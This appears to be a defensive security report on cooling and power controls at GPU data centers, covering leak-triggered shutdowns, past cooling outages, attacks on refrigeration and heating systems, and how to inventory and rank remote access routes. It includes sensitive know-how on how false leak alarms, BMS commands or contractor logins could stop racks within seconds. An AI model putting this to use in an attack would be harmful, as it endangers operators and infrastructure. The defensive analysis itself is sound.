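NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks can shut down because of water as well as heat. NVIDIA describes leak sensors at three levels, with different equipment responding at each:

- **Trays:** sensors sit at the cold plates and the inner pipes. In a compute tray, which holds GPUs, the BMC starts a shutdown timer by itself. In a switch tray, which links the GPUs, Mission Control has to send the power-off command over the network.
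- **Racks:** sensing ropes and spot sensors along the pipes report to the BMS, which the customer has to provide. The BMS cuts off the rack's power and coolant and notifies Mission Control.
- **The data center:** more sensors watch the CDUs and the building's pipes. A leak along a row can shut down the whole row.

According to NVIDIA's Mission Control manual (2025), the BMS reports its known equipment and any leaks outside the trays to Mission Control, which sends back instructions about power and coolant. If Mission Control detects a rack-level leak, it immediately turns off the output of the rack's power shelves and notifies the BMS, which then isolates the rack. A false leak report in either system can therefore turn off a rack. Because Mission Control sends instructions to the BMS, someone who takes over the cluster software also gains some influence over breakers and valves on the OT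 side.

By default, the software turns off more equipment as more devices leak. If one or two trays leak, only those trays lose power. At higher counts, the software turns off the rack, then the row, the room and the building. These counts are the same at any size of site, so a very large site would reach them with only a tiny fraction of its trays leaking. Administrators can change or remove the rules and can add a grace period before a shutdown. An owner of thousands of trays should decide whether to let software turn off a whole room or building.

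The order of the steps also matters, because if a valve closes while the rack still has power, the GPUs have only stationary coolant and the protection inside the servers. NVIDIA lists the breakers before the valves. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has built valve-control software called Valvey that can isolate one rack without disturbing others on the same CDU, so a real leak doesn't stop the neighboring racks. Valvey can also carry out an emergency shutdown automatically, so its commands need as much protection as the BMS's.

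**A false leak alarm can stop machines that never overheated.** To stop GPUs with heat, an attacker has to push them to their temperature limit, which may take minutes and leaves a record of rising temperatures. A false leak alarm leaves no such record, so staff who check only temperatures won't find the cause.

NVIDIA groups false alarms with sensor faults, for which both Mission Control and the BMS call for an on-site inspection. This helps only if the system recognizes the reading as faulty, and a convincing false reading looks like a real leak. A better remedy is to confirm the alarm with a second signal where time allows. Ignoring leak alarms would be worse than responding to false ones, since water could reach live electronics.

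Some of this protection still works when the network fails. A compute tray's BMC can still run its shutdown timer, and a BMS wired directly to its sensors and breakers can still isolate a rack. But Mission Control can no longer turn off a leaking switch tray or warn the BMS. The two systems exchange a signal every five seconds by default, so each can detect when the other stops responding.

### Pumps and power equipment that trip

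A CDU's automatic trip mainly protects the CDU and the room around it. The CDU's local controller typically stops the pumps when liquid is leaking or when coolant runs low, since running dry can wreck a pump. This is the worst kind of cooling failure for the GPUs because the flow stops altogether.

The trip logic usually runs in the CDU, so it works without the network. But a stop command from the BMS would affect the racks the same way as a trip, and on some units the BMS may be able to change the trip limits. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which limits can be changed remotely, and whether the racks cut their own power when the pumps stop.

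A shutdown triggered by the UPS works differently because it normally depends on a network message. When the battery runs low, the UPS sends this message to software on the servers, which saves what it can and turns them off. If the network is down, the message never arrives and the servers run until the battery is empty. If someone sends a false message, the servers shut down even though the main supply is fine.

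Racks can also lose power when the electrical equipment overheats. Nebius, another GPU cloud company, describes such a failure in its *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). On August 19, 2026, a storm disabled both the chilled-water cooling and the BMS at a data center Nebius used. The halls overheated within about two hours, and the power systems in several racks tripped. Every server in those racks shut off at once, regardless of how hot its chips were.

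### When operators cut the load

Operators can turn off some machines so that the rest stay within limits. This is the only one of the seven responses that lets people choose what to shut down first, such as test jobs before storage. It also gives operators more time. By the storage formula, a cooling loop that would last 75 seconds at full load lasts 150 seconds if they remove half the load at the start.

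On November 20, 2026, CoreWeave powered down some computing capacity to reduce heat during a cooling failure. It had already done this before its first public update on the failure, according to the copy of that update in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026).

Nebius missed its chance to act before its servers overheated. The chilled water stopped at about 08:30 UTC, and the company's temperature records began rising at about 09:15, but nobody had set an alert on that trend. Engineers received their first page at 10:15, when components were already overheating. By the time they considered cutting the load, about a quarter of the affected servers had shut down on their own.

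Nebius had most of two hours to respond, but a liquid-cooled hall that loses its pumps has only seconds. Its load has to fall automatically, and people can only decide in advance which machines slow down or shut off first. Slowdown and shutdown commands also need a working network. Nebius lost racks that ran the region's control software, which would have made a late attempt at an orderly shutdown even harder.

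### Why one rack can stop a whole training job

Training a large model usually involves splitting the data among groups of GPUs, each of which calculates corrections to its own copy of the model. The groups combine their corrections before any of them starts the next step, which keeps the copies identical. If a rack turns off, the other racks wait for its results until the software stops the job. Staff or software must then restart the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

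Losing a rack is worse when a model is too large to fit on one GPU. Engineers divide such a model among many GPUs, so the lost rack may hold a part that the other GPUs in its group need for every calculation.

Suppose one job uses all 110,592 GPUs at NVIDIA's example site and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. If losing one rack, which holds less than 0.1% of the GPUs, stops the job at a random moment, the job loses 15 minutes of work on average. That is about 27,600 GPU-hours across the site, not counting the time to restart.

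A throttled chip delays the others for the same reason. NVIDIA's optional Sync Boost feature limits every GPU in a group to the speed of the slowest.

Operators can reduce the effect with spare racks, frequent checkpoints and software, such as Mission Control, that restarts jobs automatically. Some training software can drop a lost group of GPUs and continue with the others. Inference (answering users' requests) tolerates losses better because separate copies of a model can run independently. During the August failure, Nebius's inference service used other regions to keep serving existing traffic, although it had trouble adding capacity there.

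A failure in a few racks can disrupt many other machines. Virtual machines in Nebius's region lost their outside connections for about two hours because all the network gateways lost power at the same time. A site can lower this risk by spreading its gateways, storage and control servers across separate cooling loops and power supplies.

### Cooling failures at working sites

Accidents show how these protections behave together. The table covers eight, none reported as an attack. Its CoreWeave entries rely on copies of the company's status updates from outages.live and Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026). The Amazon entry relies on *AWS us-east-1 outage impacting Cloud NGFW Services* (2026), a notice from Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose service ran on AWS.

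| Site and date | Cause | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Australia, August 2023 | Lightning and a voltage dip stopped chillers | Some computing and storage equipment shut down | Nearly 12 hours; over four days for some services |
| Equinix, Singapore, October 2023 | A contractor mistakenly sent a signal that closed valves on the chilled-water tanks | Two banks turned to backup sites, where further faults delayed them | Into the next day |
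| CyrusOne, near Chicago, November 2025 | The chiller plant failed | The exchange operator CME halted trading; CyrusOne brought in temporary cooling | More than ten hours |
| Amazon, Northern Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling failed in one zone | Staff restored cooling in steps, more slowly than they expected | At least 16 hours |
| Nebius, August 2026 | A storm disabled the BMS and the chilled water | Equipment shut down on heat; the building's operator ran the cooling manually | About six hours to stable temperatures; 24 hours to restore all reserved GPUs |
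| CoreWeave, October 22, 2026 | The site lost both utility power feeds | Some racks went through an emergency power-off | 11 days and 8 hours |
| CoreWeave, November 20, 2026 | Cooling failed; CoreWeave's updates give no cause | Staff powered down some computing capacity | 17 hours 39 minutes |
| CoreWeave, November 26, 2026 | Cooling failed; CoreWeave's updates give no cause | Staff restored power and cooling in batches | Still open on December 3 |

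The Singapore case is the closest to an attack in its mechanism. One wrong signal during planned work shut off the cooling. An intruder with the same access could have sent the same signal, and the first symptoms would have looked identical.

All three CoreWeave incidents happened in one zone, US-EAST-15A, within five weeks. In October the site switched to generators, and cooling was back within about two and a half hours of the first notice. Air-cooled machines returned before liquid-cooled ones. On October 23 CoreWeave said it did not expect another power failure, but a little over a day later the site lost utility power and cooling again.

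The November 20 failure disrupted storage as well as computing. The November 26 failure affected liquid-cooled GPUs in a single data hall, according to outages.live. A week later, the site still listed it as unresolved, with cooling restored but no expected completion time. The entry had not changed in seven days, so it may have been out of date, and the GPUs may have been back on for part of that week.

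Repeated failures at one site suggest a shared weakness, but the published updates neither confirm nor rule this out. Customers can also learn little about the cause from these updates, because "cooling issue" could mean a worn pump, a mistaken command or a malicious one. A tenant who needs to know the cause should get a contractual right to the root-cause report.

Cooling outages can also shut down smaller clusters. One on August 18, 2026, took down most of a University of Wisconsin cluster and interrupted its jobs, according to CHTC's *[HPC] Down nodes due to cooling outage* (2026). Staff brought the affected machines back about five and a half hours after the first notice.

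### What protection saves and what can still break

Automatic shutdown probably saves most GPUs. Neither Nebius's analysis nor CoreWeave's updates mention GPUs destroyed by heat, although both companies had to repair some equipment before returning it to service. Nebius was still fixing individual servers several days later and gave no count of ruined parts. This is only weak evidence that most GPUs survived, because companies have little reason to publish such numbers.

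The parts around the GPU are at greater risk. NVIDIA notes that moving air cooled these parts in earlier liquid-cooled servers. Some GPUs measure their memory's temperature and slow the memory down when it gets too hot. Storage drives, network cards, optical links and voltage regulators vary more, and some may have no thermal cutoff. A buyer can ask the server maker which parts turn themselves off, which only raise an alarm and which do neither.

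A server stops producing heat when it is turned off, but nearby servers that are still running keep warming the air around it. At Nebius, the air entering the machines peaked at 58.5 °C, more than 30 degrees above ASHRAE's guideline. The network linking the GPUs was among the first equipment to show symptoms, around the time of the first GPU temperature alerts.

A sudden loss of power can also leave data inconsistent. Nebius's object storage lost nothing, but some virtual disks were still listed as attached to servers that had lost power, and nobody could use or delete them until engineers corrected the records. An orderly shutdown would probably have avoided much of this, which is another reason to cut the load early.

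A GPU's built-in protections do not protect the data center's cooling and power equipment. 1GServers' *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026) describes two disturbances about 25 minutes apart in the utility supply at a Phoenix data center that August. They set off a series of chiller failures, and the repeated interruptions damaged chiller parts. Heat then disrupted the breakers feeding customers' racks. The operator had to bring in a temporary chiller by crane and replace damaged components before restoring normal service.

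Liquid-cooled racks may also need repairs. After the October power failure, CoreWeave could not restart some of its racks until technicians serviced their coolant. It first expected them back the next morning, but some still needed servicing that evening.

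## Judging who might attack and how likely it is

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stopping a data center by tampering with its cooling controls. Dragos considers data-center cooling a plausible target but calls the idea hypothetical, and its examples of cooling failures are accidents. Any estimate of the risk to GPU clusters therefore has to be based on attacks against similar equipment in food stores, heating networks and power plants.

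The clean record is only mildly reassuring, because companies often give no cause when cooling fails, and staff can mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, as they did at a Polish power plant in 2025. The table lists the most relevant attacks, starting with those closest to a GPU cluster.

| Case | Resemblance to a GPU cluster's cooling | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Close: chillers also depend on compressors | Ruined compressors; over a week of lost production | Account by the firm that responded |
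| French blood service, November 2026 | Fairly close: cold rooms with monitoring and alarms | No blood products lost | The victim's statement |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Fairly close: networked cooling controllers, though small and mass-produced | About 700 sites hit; at least 15 fires | Official finding |
| Heating in Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Moderate: water-heating controls that communicate over Modbus | Over 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days | A security company's report |
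| Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Moderate: a large plant with its own operators | Short stoppage; customers kept heat and power | Official finding |
| British power facility, July 2026 | Unknown | Four-day shutdown | Press report |

### The BRG scenario

The account that most resembles an attack on a GPU cluster is a hypothetical one in *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, an article from the consulting firm BRG. An attacker tricks a maintenance technician into giving up a login and uses it to enter a data center's BMS. The attacker silences alarms, reduces the cooling in one hall and hides the change from the operators. Within forty minutes the servers overheat, and interlocks then cut power to the room. Customers lose service for about three hours.

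BRG calls this a "case study-style scenario" and names no operator or date. Some lines could mislead a reader into thinking the attack happened, such as the mention of a post-incident review and the remark that such attacks are "not theoretical". BRG may have drawn on real incidents, but it doesn't say so. The article is useful for planning an exercise, but it shouldn't count as evidence of a real attack.

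The scenario depends on four failures: technicians share a login, the BMS doesn't require two-factor authentication, hardly anyone monitors changes to the BMS, and the backup cooling doesn't start. Fixing any one of these might have prevented or shortened the outage.

BRG's comments on insurance suggest that the clean record may be missing real attacks. A three-hour outage would probably end before a policy started paying, and property insurance usually requires physical damage, so attacks of this size could happen without appearing in insurance claims.

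### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

On the night of October 11, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food-retail sites. The French government's account, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), reports heavy stock losses and at least 15 fires. The attackers also reached small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. They tampered with equipment at small hydroelectric plants too, with moderate effects, and French officials consider this part of the same attack.

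France's finance minister said the October attack damaged about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to James (2026), in *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*. The attackers could hit 7% of supermarkets in one night because the stores had similar equipment, and a method that worked in one would probably have worked in others. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, traces the attack to systems from one supplier, Danfoss.

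A supermarket freezer is easier than a chiller to use against what it cools, because many freezers have heaters for melting frost. According to French television, the attackers set those defrost cycles to run continuously. A facility water loop normally has no heater, but an attacker doesn't need one, because the GPUs produce heat themselves and, once the cooling stops, warm up much faster than frozen food.

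On November 9, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026) reports the Paris prosecutor's reasons: a method typical of the unit, the use of Farsi, and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. Attackers can fake a language and disguise an address, so the method is probably the strongest evidence of the three. French intelligence services took part in the finding and may have stronger evidence. Still, the government made this judgment at the start of a criminal investigation, and no court has tested it.

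A second series of attacks began on the night of November 1. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists retailers in seven countries, from Portugal to Estonia, later reports from four more countries, and attempted attacks on British meat-processing plants. The French finding covers only October. Martin's *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency said in early November that investigators might never identify who was behind the second series.

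The French blood service was among the November victims. Someone attacked it through an outside supplier of refrigeration equipment and raised the temperature and defrost settings to very high levels in cold rooms at three sites. The service's alarms detected the change. Staff regained control of some equipment, disabled the rest and moved the blood products elsewhere. The service reported no losses.

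Press reports add that the attackers changed a setting from about −30 °C to 110 °C. This was only the setpoint, although Coker writes as if the rooms had reached that temperature. A butcher in Athens found a unit set to 150 °C. A technician needed about two hours to regain control, but the owner said the meat was unharmed. For a defender, the time between a bad setting and real harm matters more than how extreme the setting is. That time is hours for a butcher's freezer but may be only a minute or two for a liquid-cooled rack, even with its pumps running.

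NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) describes the most damaging case, which is also one of the least documented. In May, intruders changed safety limits on an unnamed Israeli food producer's industrial freezers, disabled alerts and ran the compressors until they failed beyond repair. Production stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. The details come from Omri Segev Moyal, whose company responded to the attack and doesn't name its client.

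Moyal blames a group called Cyber Isnaad Front. CERT-FR lists that name among the public identities of Shahid Kaveh and notes that the unit claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April. This supports Moyal's view of who was responsible, but not his account of how the compressors failed. If that account is right, a data center could face the same kind of loss, because chillers also have compressors, which can take far longer to replace than a GPU takes to restart.

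On November 5, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers worldwide. *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (Climate Control News, 2026) quotes their list of possible effects, which includes fire, lost stock and changes to equipment lifespan. *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agencies named healthcare, food, chemicals and transportation as sectors that rely on such equipment. Data centers are not on that list, so the warning is evidence of attacks on the equipment but not of plans to attack GPU sites.

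Freezers at several US military stores also switched into defrost or heating in August. NPR counts these incidents among the attacks, but Matishak calls them malfunctions that the Defense Department's inspector general and others are investigating. The incidents shouldn't count as attacks until the investigators report.

### Heating and power plants

In January 2024, attackers cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv for almost two days, in freezing weather. Dragos described the attack that July and named the malware FrostyGoop. It communicated with the heating company's controllers over Modbus, which data centers also use for pumps and chillers. The malware caused false measurements and made the system malfunction. A cooling plant that received similar false readings might slow its pumps because the water already seemed cold enough.

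We can learn more from the attack in Poland about how a well-staffed site copes. On December 29, 2025, intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water-treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's owner assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information.

The stoppage was identified as an attack because Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, knew of other attacks that day on 30 renewable-energy sites and a larger heat and power plant. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team therefore treated the stoppage as a possible attack from the start. If the intruders had chosen only this plant, the stoppage might still be recorded as a contractor's error.

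The operators began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders stayed on the network until about 10:10. The operators reset the plant's controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The intruders had also wrecked the device they had entered through, and the investigation took more than three months.

The intruders had spent eleven days preparing. They broke into a wind farm, then moved through a private mobile-data network run by the regional grid company into the heat plant. They also connected to two variable-speed drives, which control motors such as those on pumps, but CERT Polska couldn't determine what they did there. They tried to reach another maker's drives but failed, most likely because they hadn't studied them well enough.

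The British case is much less certain. TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*, a security vendor's blog post, relays a report in The Telegraph that hackers linked to Iran disabled a power facility for four days in July 2026. Nobody has publicly identified the site or explained how the attackers got in. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

TrendAI points out that the operators may have kept the plant off while they checked that it was safe to restart. The four days may therefore reflect caution more than damage. A GPU operator could face a similar delay, because a cluster shouldn't return to full load until someone has confirmed that its cooling controls can be trusted.

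### Who would want to stop a GPU cluster

Money is the simplest motive. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, NVIDIA's example site with 110,592 GPUs would lose about $5.3 million per idle day, so its owner might pay to end an outage. But criminals can already extort companies by locking ordinary business computers, and they can reuse that method on thousands of victims. None of the six cases in the table is known to be an extortion attempt. Still, a gang that breaks into a data center's office network might find the BMS and use it to pressure the owner into paying.

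Activists have attacked industrial controls before. CISA's joint advisory *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure* (December 2025) calls such attacks opportunistic, meaning that the attackers target whatever systems they can reach. Data centers also have opponents. In 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Nothing links that shooting to hackers, but it suggests that a few opponents are willing to break the law.

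War gives a government a stronger reason to attack. Drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, and Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. If France is right about the supermarkets, Iran can also sabotage cooling controls on a large scale. There is no public evidence that it has done so at a data center.

A site can also become a target because of who made its equipment. In November 2023, Shahid Kaveh claimed responsibility for a campaign against Unitronics, an Israeli company whose industrial controllers customers in the United States and Europe also use. A data center with no connection to a conflict could still own controllers made by a company on one side of it.

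Older evidence of government interest is weaker. Classified documents leaked in July 2021 and attributed to Iran's government described plans to research building management systems. Dragos suggests that such research could precede attacks on cooling, but an attack would require much more than research. Dragos also tracks a group it calls CHERNOVITE, whose toolkit, PIPEDREAM, works through widely used industrial protocols and includes a module that can change values on a type of server common in data centers. Dragos describes this ability as theoretical and reports no use of it against a data center.

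**Sabotage of a rival's AI project** is the motive most specific to GPU clusters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) predicts that if a country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. It argues that fear of this, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, could deter any country from seeking such dominance. Its steps of escalation run from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or nearby power plants, and finally to physical strikes.

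Critics doubt that this would work as deterrence. They include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND, who wrote *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A government may not know how close its rival is, so it could attack too early or too late. A developer can spread its work over several sites. An attack on another great power's territory could also start the kind of conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

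Cooling sabotage suits covert delay better than deterrence. A threat deters only if the other side knows who is making it, whereas a disguised cooling fault works best when nobody recognizes it as an attack. The delay may be short, however. Losing one rack sets a training job back perhaps 15 minutes plus the time to restart, and even CoreWeave's long power failure in October lasted 11 days. To delay a project for months, an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace or attack repeatedly.

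For most commercial sites, the most likely attacker is probably someone who finds a reachable controller or a contractor's login and cares little about what the cooling protects. For the few sites that train the most advanced models, deliberate targeting by a government deserves more weight. Six cases are far too few to estimate a yearly probability, especially since nobody knows how many attacks failed or went unnoticed.

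### How AI may change who can attack

Attacking unfamiliar equipment takes skill, and AI may be making that skill easier to acquire. Moyal thinks AI has already helped destroy cooling equipment. He told NPR that the attackers in Israel tried so many combinations of settings so quickly that "it wasn't human". This is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can also change settings faster than a person. He also observed that the attackers went very quickly from experimenting with the system to understanding how to configure it, which is more suggestive. An AI model could plausibly have helped with that, but so could a manual and some practice on similar equipment.

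### The case that an attack is unlikely

Data centers are valuable targets and have had networked cooling for decades, yet nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that stopped one through its cooling system. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that such an attack is harder than it looks or that attackers have better options. This argument has four main parts, some better supported by evidence than others.

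The first is redundancy. A large data center has spare pumps, chillers and power feeds, and its customers may have capacity elsewhere. The attacks offer some support for this, since Polish customers kept their heat and the blood service had other cold rooms to use. But spare pumps under the same BMS can receive the same bad command, whereas a second site with separate controls probably won't. Even then, operators usually can't move a training job that fills a whole cluster.

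Staff on site are another strength. They caught the problem at the blood service and restored the Polish plant before customers noticed, which is good evidence that trained people can limit an attack. But they need time, and they probably won't have enough if a liquid-cooled rack's pumps stop. Staff can also misread what they see, as the Polish operators did while the intruders were still on their network.

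The best technical argument for skepticism is that large cooling plants are often custom-built and unfamiliar to attackers. The supermarket attackers could use the same method at hundreds of similar stores, whereas a data center may have its own mix of chillers, valves and programming. An intruder who doesn't understand the plant may make a change that a local controller corrects or an interlock blocks. The failed attempts on the Polish drives are a small example of this.

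This protection is limited and probably shrinking. The intruders in Poland stopped a turbine after eleven days of preparation, and a government that wants to delay a rival's AI project can prepare for much longer. GPU halls are also becoming more alike as builders follow published designs such as NVIDIA's and buy CDUs from the same manufacturers, so an attacker who learns one site may find the next one familiar.

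Finally, physical attacks can be easier. The attackers who hit Amazon's sites with drones didn't need to understand a BMS, and drones can destroy buildings as well as stop computers. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that "there's a minimal number of things" data centers can do against bombs. For a country already at war and within range, the evidence supports the skeptic, because drones have caused confirmed data-center outages and no cooling hack is confirmed to have done so.

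The argument is much weaker for a government that wants to avoid open war or can't reach its target with weapons. France took four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the supermarket attacks, then summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised European sanctions. A drone strike on 700 French shops would have provoked a far stronger response.

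## Finding the remote routes into the controls

Defenders need to find every reachable controller and contractor login before an attacker does, but they may not know about all of them. Contractors sometimes connect equipment through a cellular router that the owner has no record of, as Cheek reports in *427 or 4 Devices* (2026), a study by the security company Flare.

### Listing the equipment and its connections

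The inventory starts with everything that can change cooling or power. Cisco's *Securing Data Center Gray Space* lists chillers, pumps, motor drives, CDUs and air handlers for cooling, and generators, fuel controls, UPS units and batteries for power. A GPU site should add the valves and breakers that can isolate a rack, the leak sensors that trigger them, and the cluster software that sends instructions to the BMS.

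CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with agencies from five other countries, recommends both a physical inspection and a network survey. Each finds things the other misses. Someone walking through the plant room may see a modem that isn't on any diagram, while the network survey may show a pump controller contacting a server abroad.

The guide lists 14 high-priority facts to record about each device, including its location, maker, model, network address and user accounts. It gives medium priority to the device's owner and low priority to its main means of communication (wired, wireless or cellular). Both should rank higher in a search for remote routes, because a cellular link can bypass the site's firewall, and someone has to know whom to call to close it in an emergency.

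Staff next work backward from each device. They identify what can send it commands, then what can reach that sender, and so on until the path leads outside the site.

| Route | Why people overlook it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Direct internet line | The facilities team may have ordered it without telling IT | Telecom bills, plant rooms and old firewall rules that let outside traffic in |
| Cellular router | A contractor put it inside a control cabinet | The cabinets themselves, and contractors' lists of SIM cards |
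| Maintenance account | It still works after the job or contract ends | Every account, compared with current staff and contracts |
| Cloud service | The equipment opens the connection from inside, so an outside scan misses it | Records of outgoing traffic, and service subscriptions |
| Gateway | It looks like one device but passes commands to many | The wiring and settings on both sides of it |
| UPS network card | Buyers often add it after installing the UPS | The card slot on each UPS |
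| Contractor's laptop | It joins the network only during visits | Visitor and maintenance logs |
| Landlord's systems | The tenant can't inspect them | The lease, and the landlord's written answers |

Besides remote repairs and cloud optimization, *OT security* (O'Brien, 2025), an Uptime Institute analysis, mentions training and software updates as reasons for these connections. In the Institute's 2025 survey, a third of operators named phishing as the main cause of their most damaging cyberattack. The survey covered more than building controls, but the result is a good reason to list people's accounts as carefully as devices.

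Staff should begin the network survey by recording existing traffic, because some old controllers crash when a scanner sends them unexpected messages. A scan from outside the site is also worth doing, but it can miss exposed devices. One scanning service found 67 devices on British mobile networks, and 61 of them were missing from the results of another service that Cheek used. Some cellular devices may have been offline when the second service scanned.

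The inventory goes out of date quickly, and CISA wants it updated whenever someone adds or removes a device, even in an emergency. That includes temporary chillers brought in after a failure, which may have their own remote connection. The list would also be very useful to an attacker, so it needs protection too. A follow-up guide covers risks from outside suppliers, according to *CISA Offers Guidance for Securing OT Systems*.

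### Ranking the routes

Security teams often rank flaws by severity score, a number from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much control it would give over the device. The basic score leaves out what the device does at a particular site. It also doesn't distinguish well between flaws in building equipment. O'Brien counted 88 flaws that four large suppliers had published in about nine months, and their average score was 7.7, which counts as high.

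It is better to rank routes first by how many racks they could stop, and then by how soon. An invented site has 64 racks of 130 kW in eight rows, and each row has its own CDU. As in the earlier worked example, each row has 2,000 kg of coolant, ten tonnes of stored water and a margin of 10 K.

| Rank | Route | Highest severity score of a known flaw | What it could stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
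| 1 | BMS contractor's remote account | None | All 64 racks, through their breakers | At once |
| 2 | CDU maker's cloud service | None | All 64 racks, by stopping the pumps | About 10 seconds |
| 3 | Landlord's chiller controls | 8.1 | All 64 racks, by warming the facility water | About 8 minutes |
| 4 | Laptop of a technician servicing one CDU | None | 8 racks | About 10 seconds |
| 5 | Generator maker's cellular link | 7.5 | Nothing until the grid fails, then the restart of all 64 racks | At the next power cut |
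| 6 | Network card on the offices' UPS | 9.8 | No racks | Not applicable |

Ranking by severity score would put the office UPS card first and leave out the contractor's account, because a working login isn't a software flaw.

The order can change with the site's wiring and workload. If the office UPS card shares a network with the CDUs, it belongs in second place with the cloud service, because an intruder could use it to reach the pumps. Intruders took a similarly indirect route into the Polish heat plant, entering through a wind farm. The technician's laptop also ranks higher at a site that runs one training job across all its racks, because losing eight racks would interrupt the whole job.

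This ranking leaves out how likely each attack is because there is too little evidence to quantify it. Where two routes could do similar harm, the one that stays open all day should come first. Severity scores and CISA's public catalog of flaws that attackers have already used can also help rank such routes. A flaw in that catalog is usually more urgent than one with a higher score that nobody is known to have exploited.

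### TrendAI's count of exposed devices

TrendAI's 2026 study *An Invisible Attack Surface* tried to measure from outside how many data centers have control equipment exposed to the internet. It reports 6,300 industrial and building-control devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers.

The data-center locations came from a Business Insider map based on permits and utility filings, which cover mostly large sites. TrendAI searched an existing database of internet-connected devices without contacting any equipment itself. It started with 73,847 records and removed duplicates, decoys and anything that didn't look like control equipment. The remaining 6,300 devices used only 3,991 internet addresses, and 143 of those addresses answered in more than one protocol, so the total may count some equipment more than once.

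The finding that attracts most attention is about age:

| First permit | Data centers | With exposed devices nearby | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 2010–2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2016–2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% |
| 2021 onward | 327 | 43 | 13.1% |

TrendAI suggests that builders in a hurry leave remote access open and that newer equipment comes ready to connect. Both explanations are plausible. If the sites were independent, a gap this large between the oldest and newest groups would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

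**The sites are not independent**, because the study located devices using internet providers' registration records, which often give one point for a whole city. Fifteen such points, all close to official city centers, hold 5,788 of the devices (92%), and one of them holds 925. A controller in an office across town therefore appears at the same spot as one inside a data center.

This can cause both false positives and false negatives. A data center close to one of these points counts as exposed because of equipment elsewhere in the city, while one 30 km away could have its own BMS on the internet and still count as unexposed. TrendAI calls its results a lower bound because its map omits small data centers, but the count also includes other people's buildings, so it may not be a lower bound.

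The age pattern could come from the same problem. The newest group's rate would fall to 4.9% if 27 of its 43 exposed sites were counted as exposed only because they stand near a city's registration point. A few points with many new data centers nearby could account for those 27. Comparing old and new sites within the same city, or repeating the analysis without the 15 points, would be a fairer test.

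TrendAI acknowledges that the devices could be anywhere in a provider's region. It argues that this strengthens its main finding, since exposed equipment exists in the same markets as data centers. That argument is hard to accept, because the study is good evidence that American cities have thousands of exposed building controls but weak evidence of who owns them.

It also found most of the devices on business internet lines instead of data-center networks, and concluded that the firewalls protecting servers often don't protect chillers. But the result would be the same if the devices were in ordinary office buildings. Still, a defender can check in an afternoon whether the chillers have a separate internet line.

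The most relevant devices are 16 from Vertiv and its Liebert brand, which specialize in data-center cooling and power. They make up about 0.25% of the total. Some probably belong to data centers, although telephone companies and office server rooms use this equipment too. Two appear 0.45 km from a known data center, but that distance also depends on the provider's records.

TrendAI sells products for finding and protecting exposed equipment and recommends them throughout the study. It also sponsored an interview about the research, CyberWire's *The Hidden Attack Surface Inside Data Centers* (2026). The raw counts may well be sound, but the conclusions call for more caution.

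### Why other counts differ

Cheek shows how much a device count depends on the search. Two reasonable searches for British devices using Modbus returned 427 and four results. The first counted everything that answered in Modbus, while the second counted only devices from one manufacturer that gave a product name, which Modbus doesn't require.

Decoys and other misleading results also made up 45% of the British data, including 271 addresses for one hosting company's own equipment. After removing the misleading results, Cheek was left with 564 addresses, including 273 for building automation, 110 for cellular routers and only 26 for industrial controllers. A defender who searches only for exposed controllers would therefore miss most of the likely routes.

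Only 11 of the 564 addresses (2%) could be traced to a named organization. Linking devices to data centers is therefore difficult in general, not just for TrendAI. An operator can avoid this problem by starting from its own contracts and addresses.

The number of exposed devices worldwide seems fairly stable. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report from the security company Bitsight, Umbelino (2026) found about 180,000 exposed addresses a month in 2025 across 15 protocols. This neither supports nor contradicts TrendAI's age pattern, because new data centers could be only a tiny part of the total.
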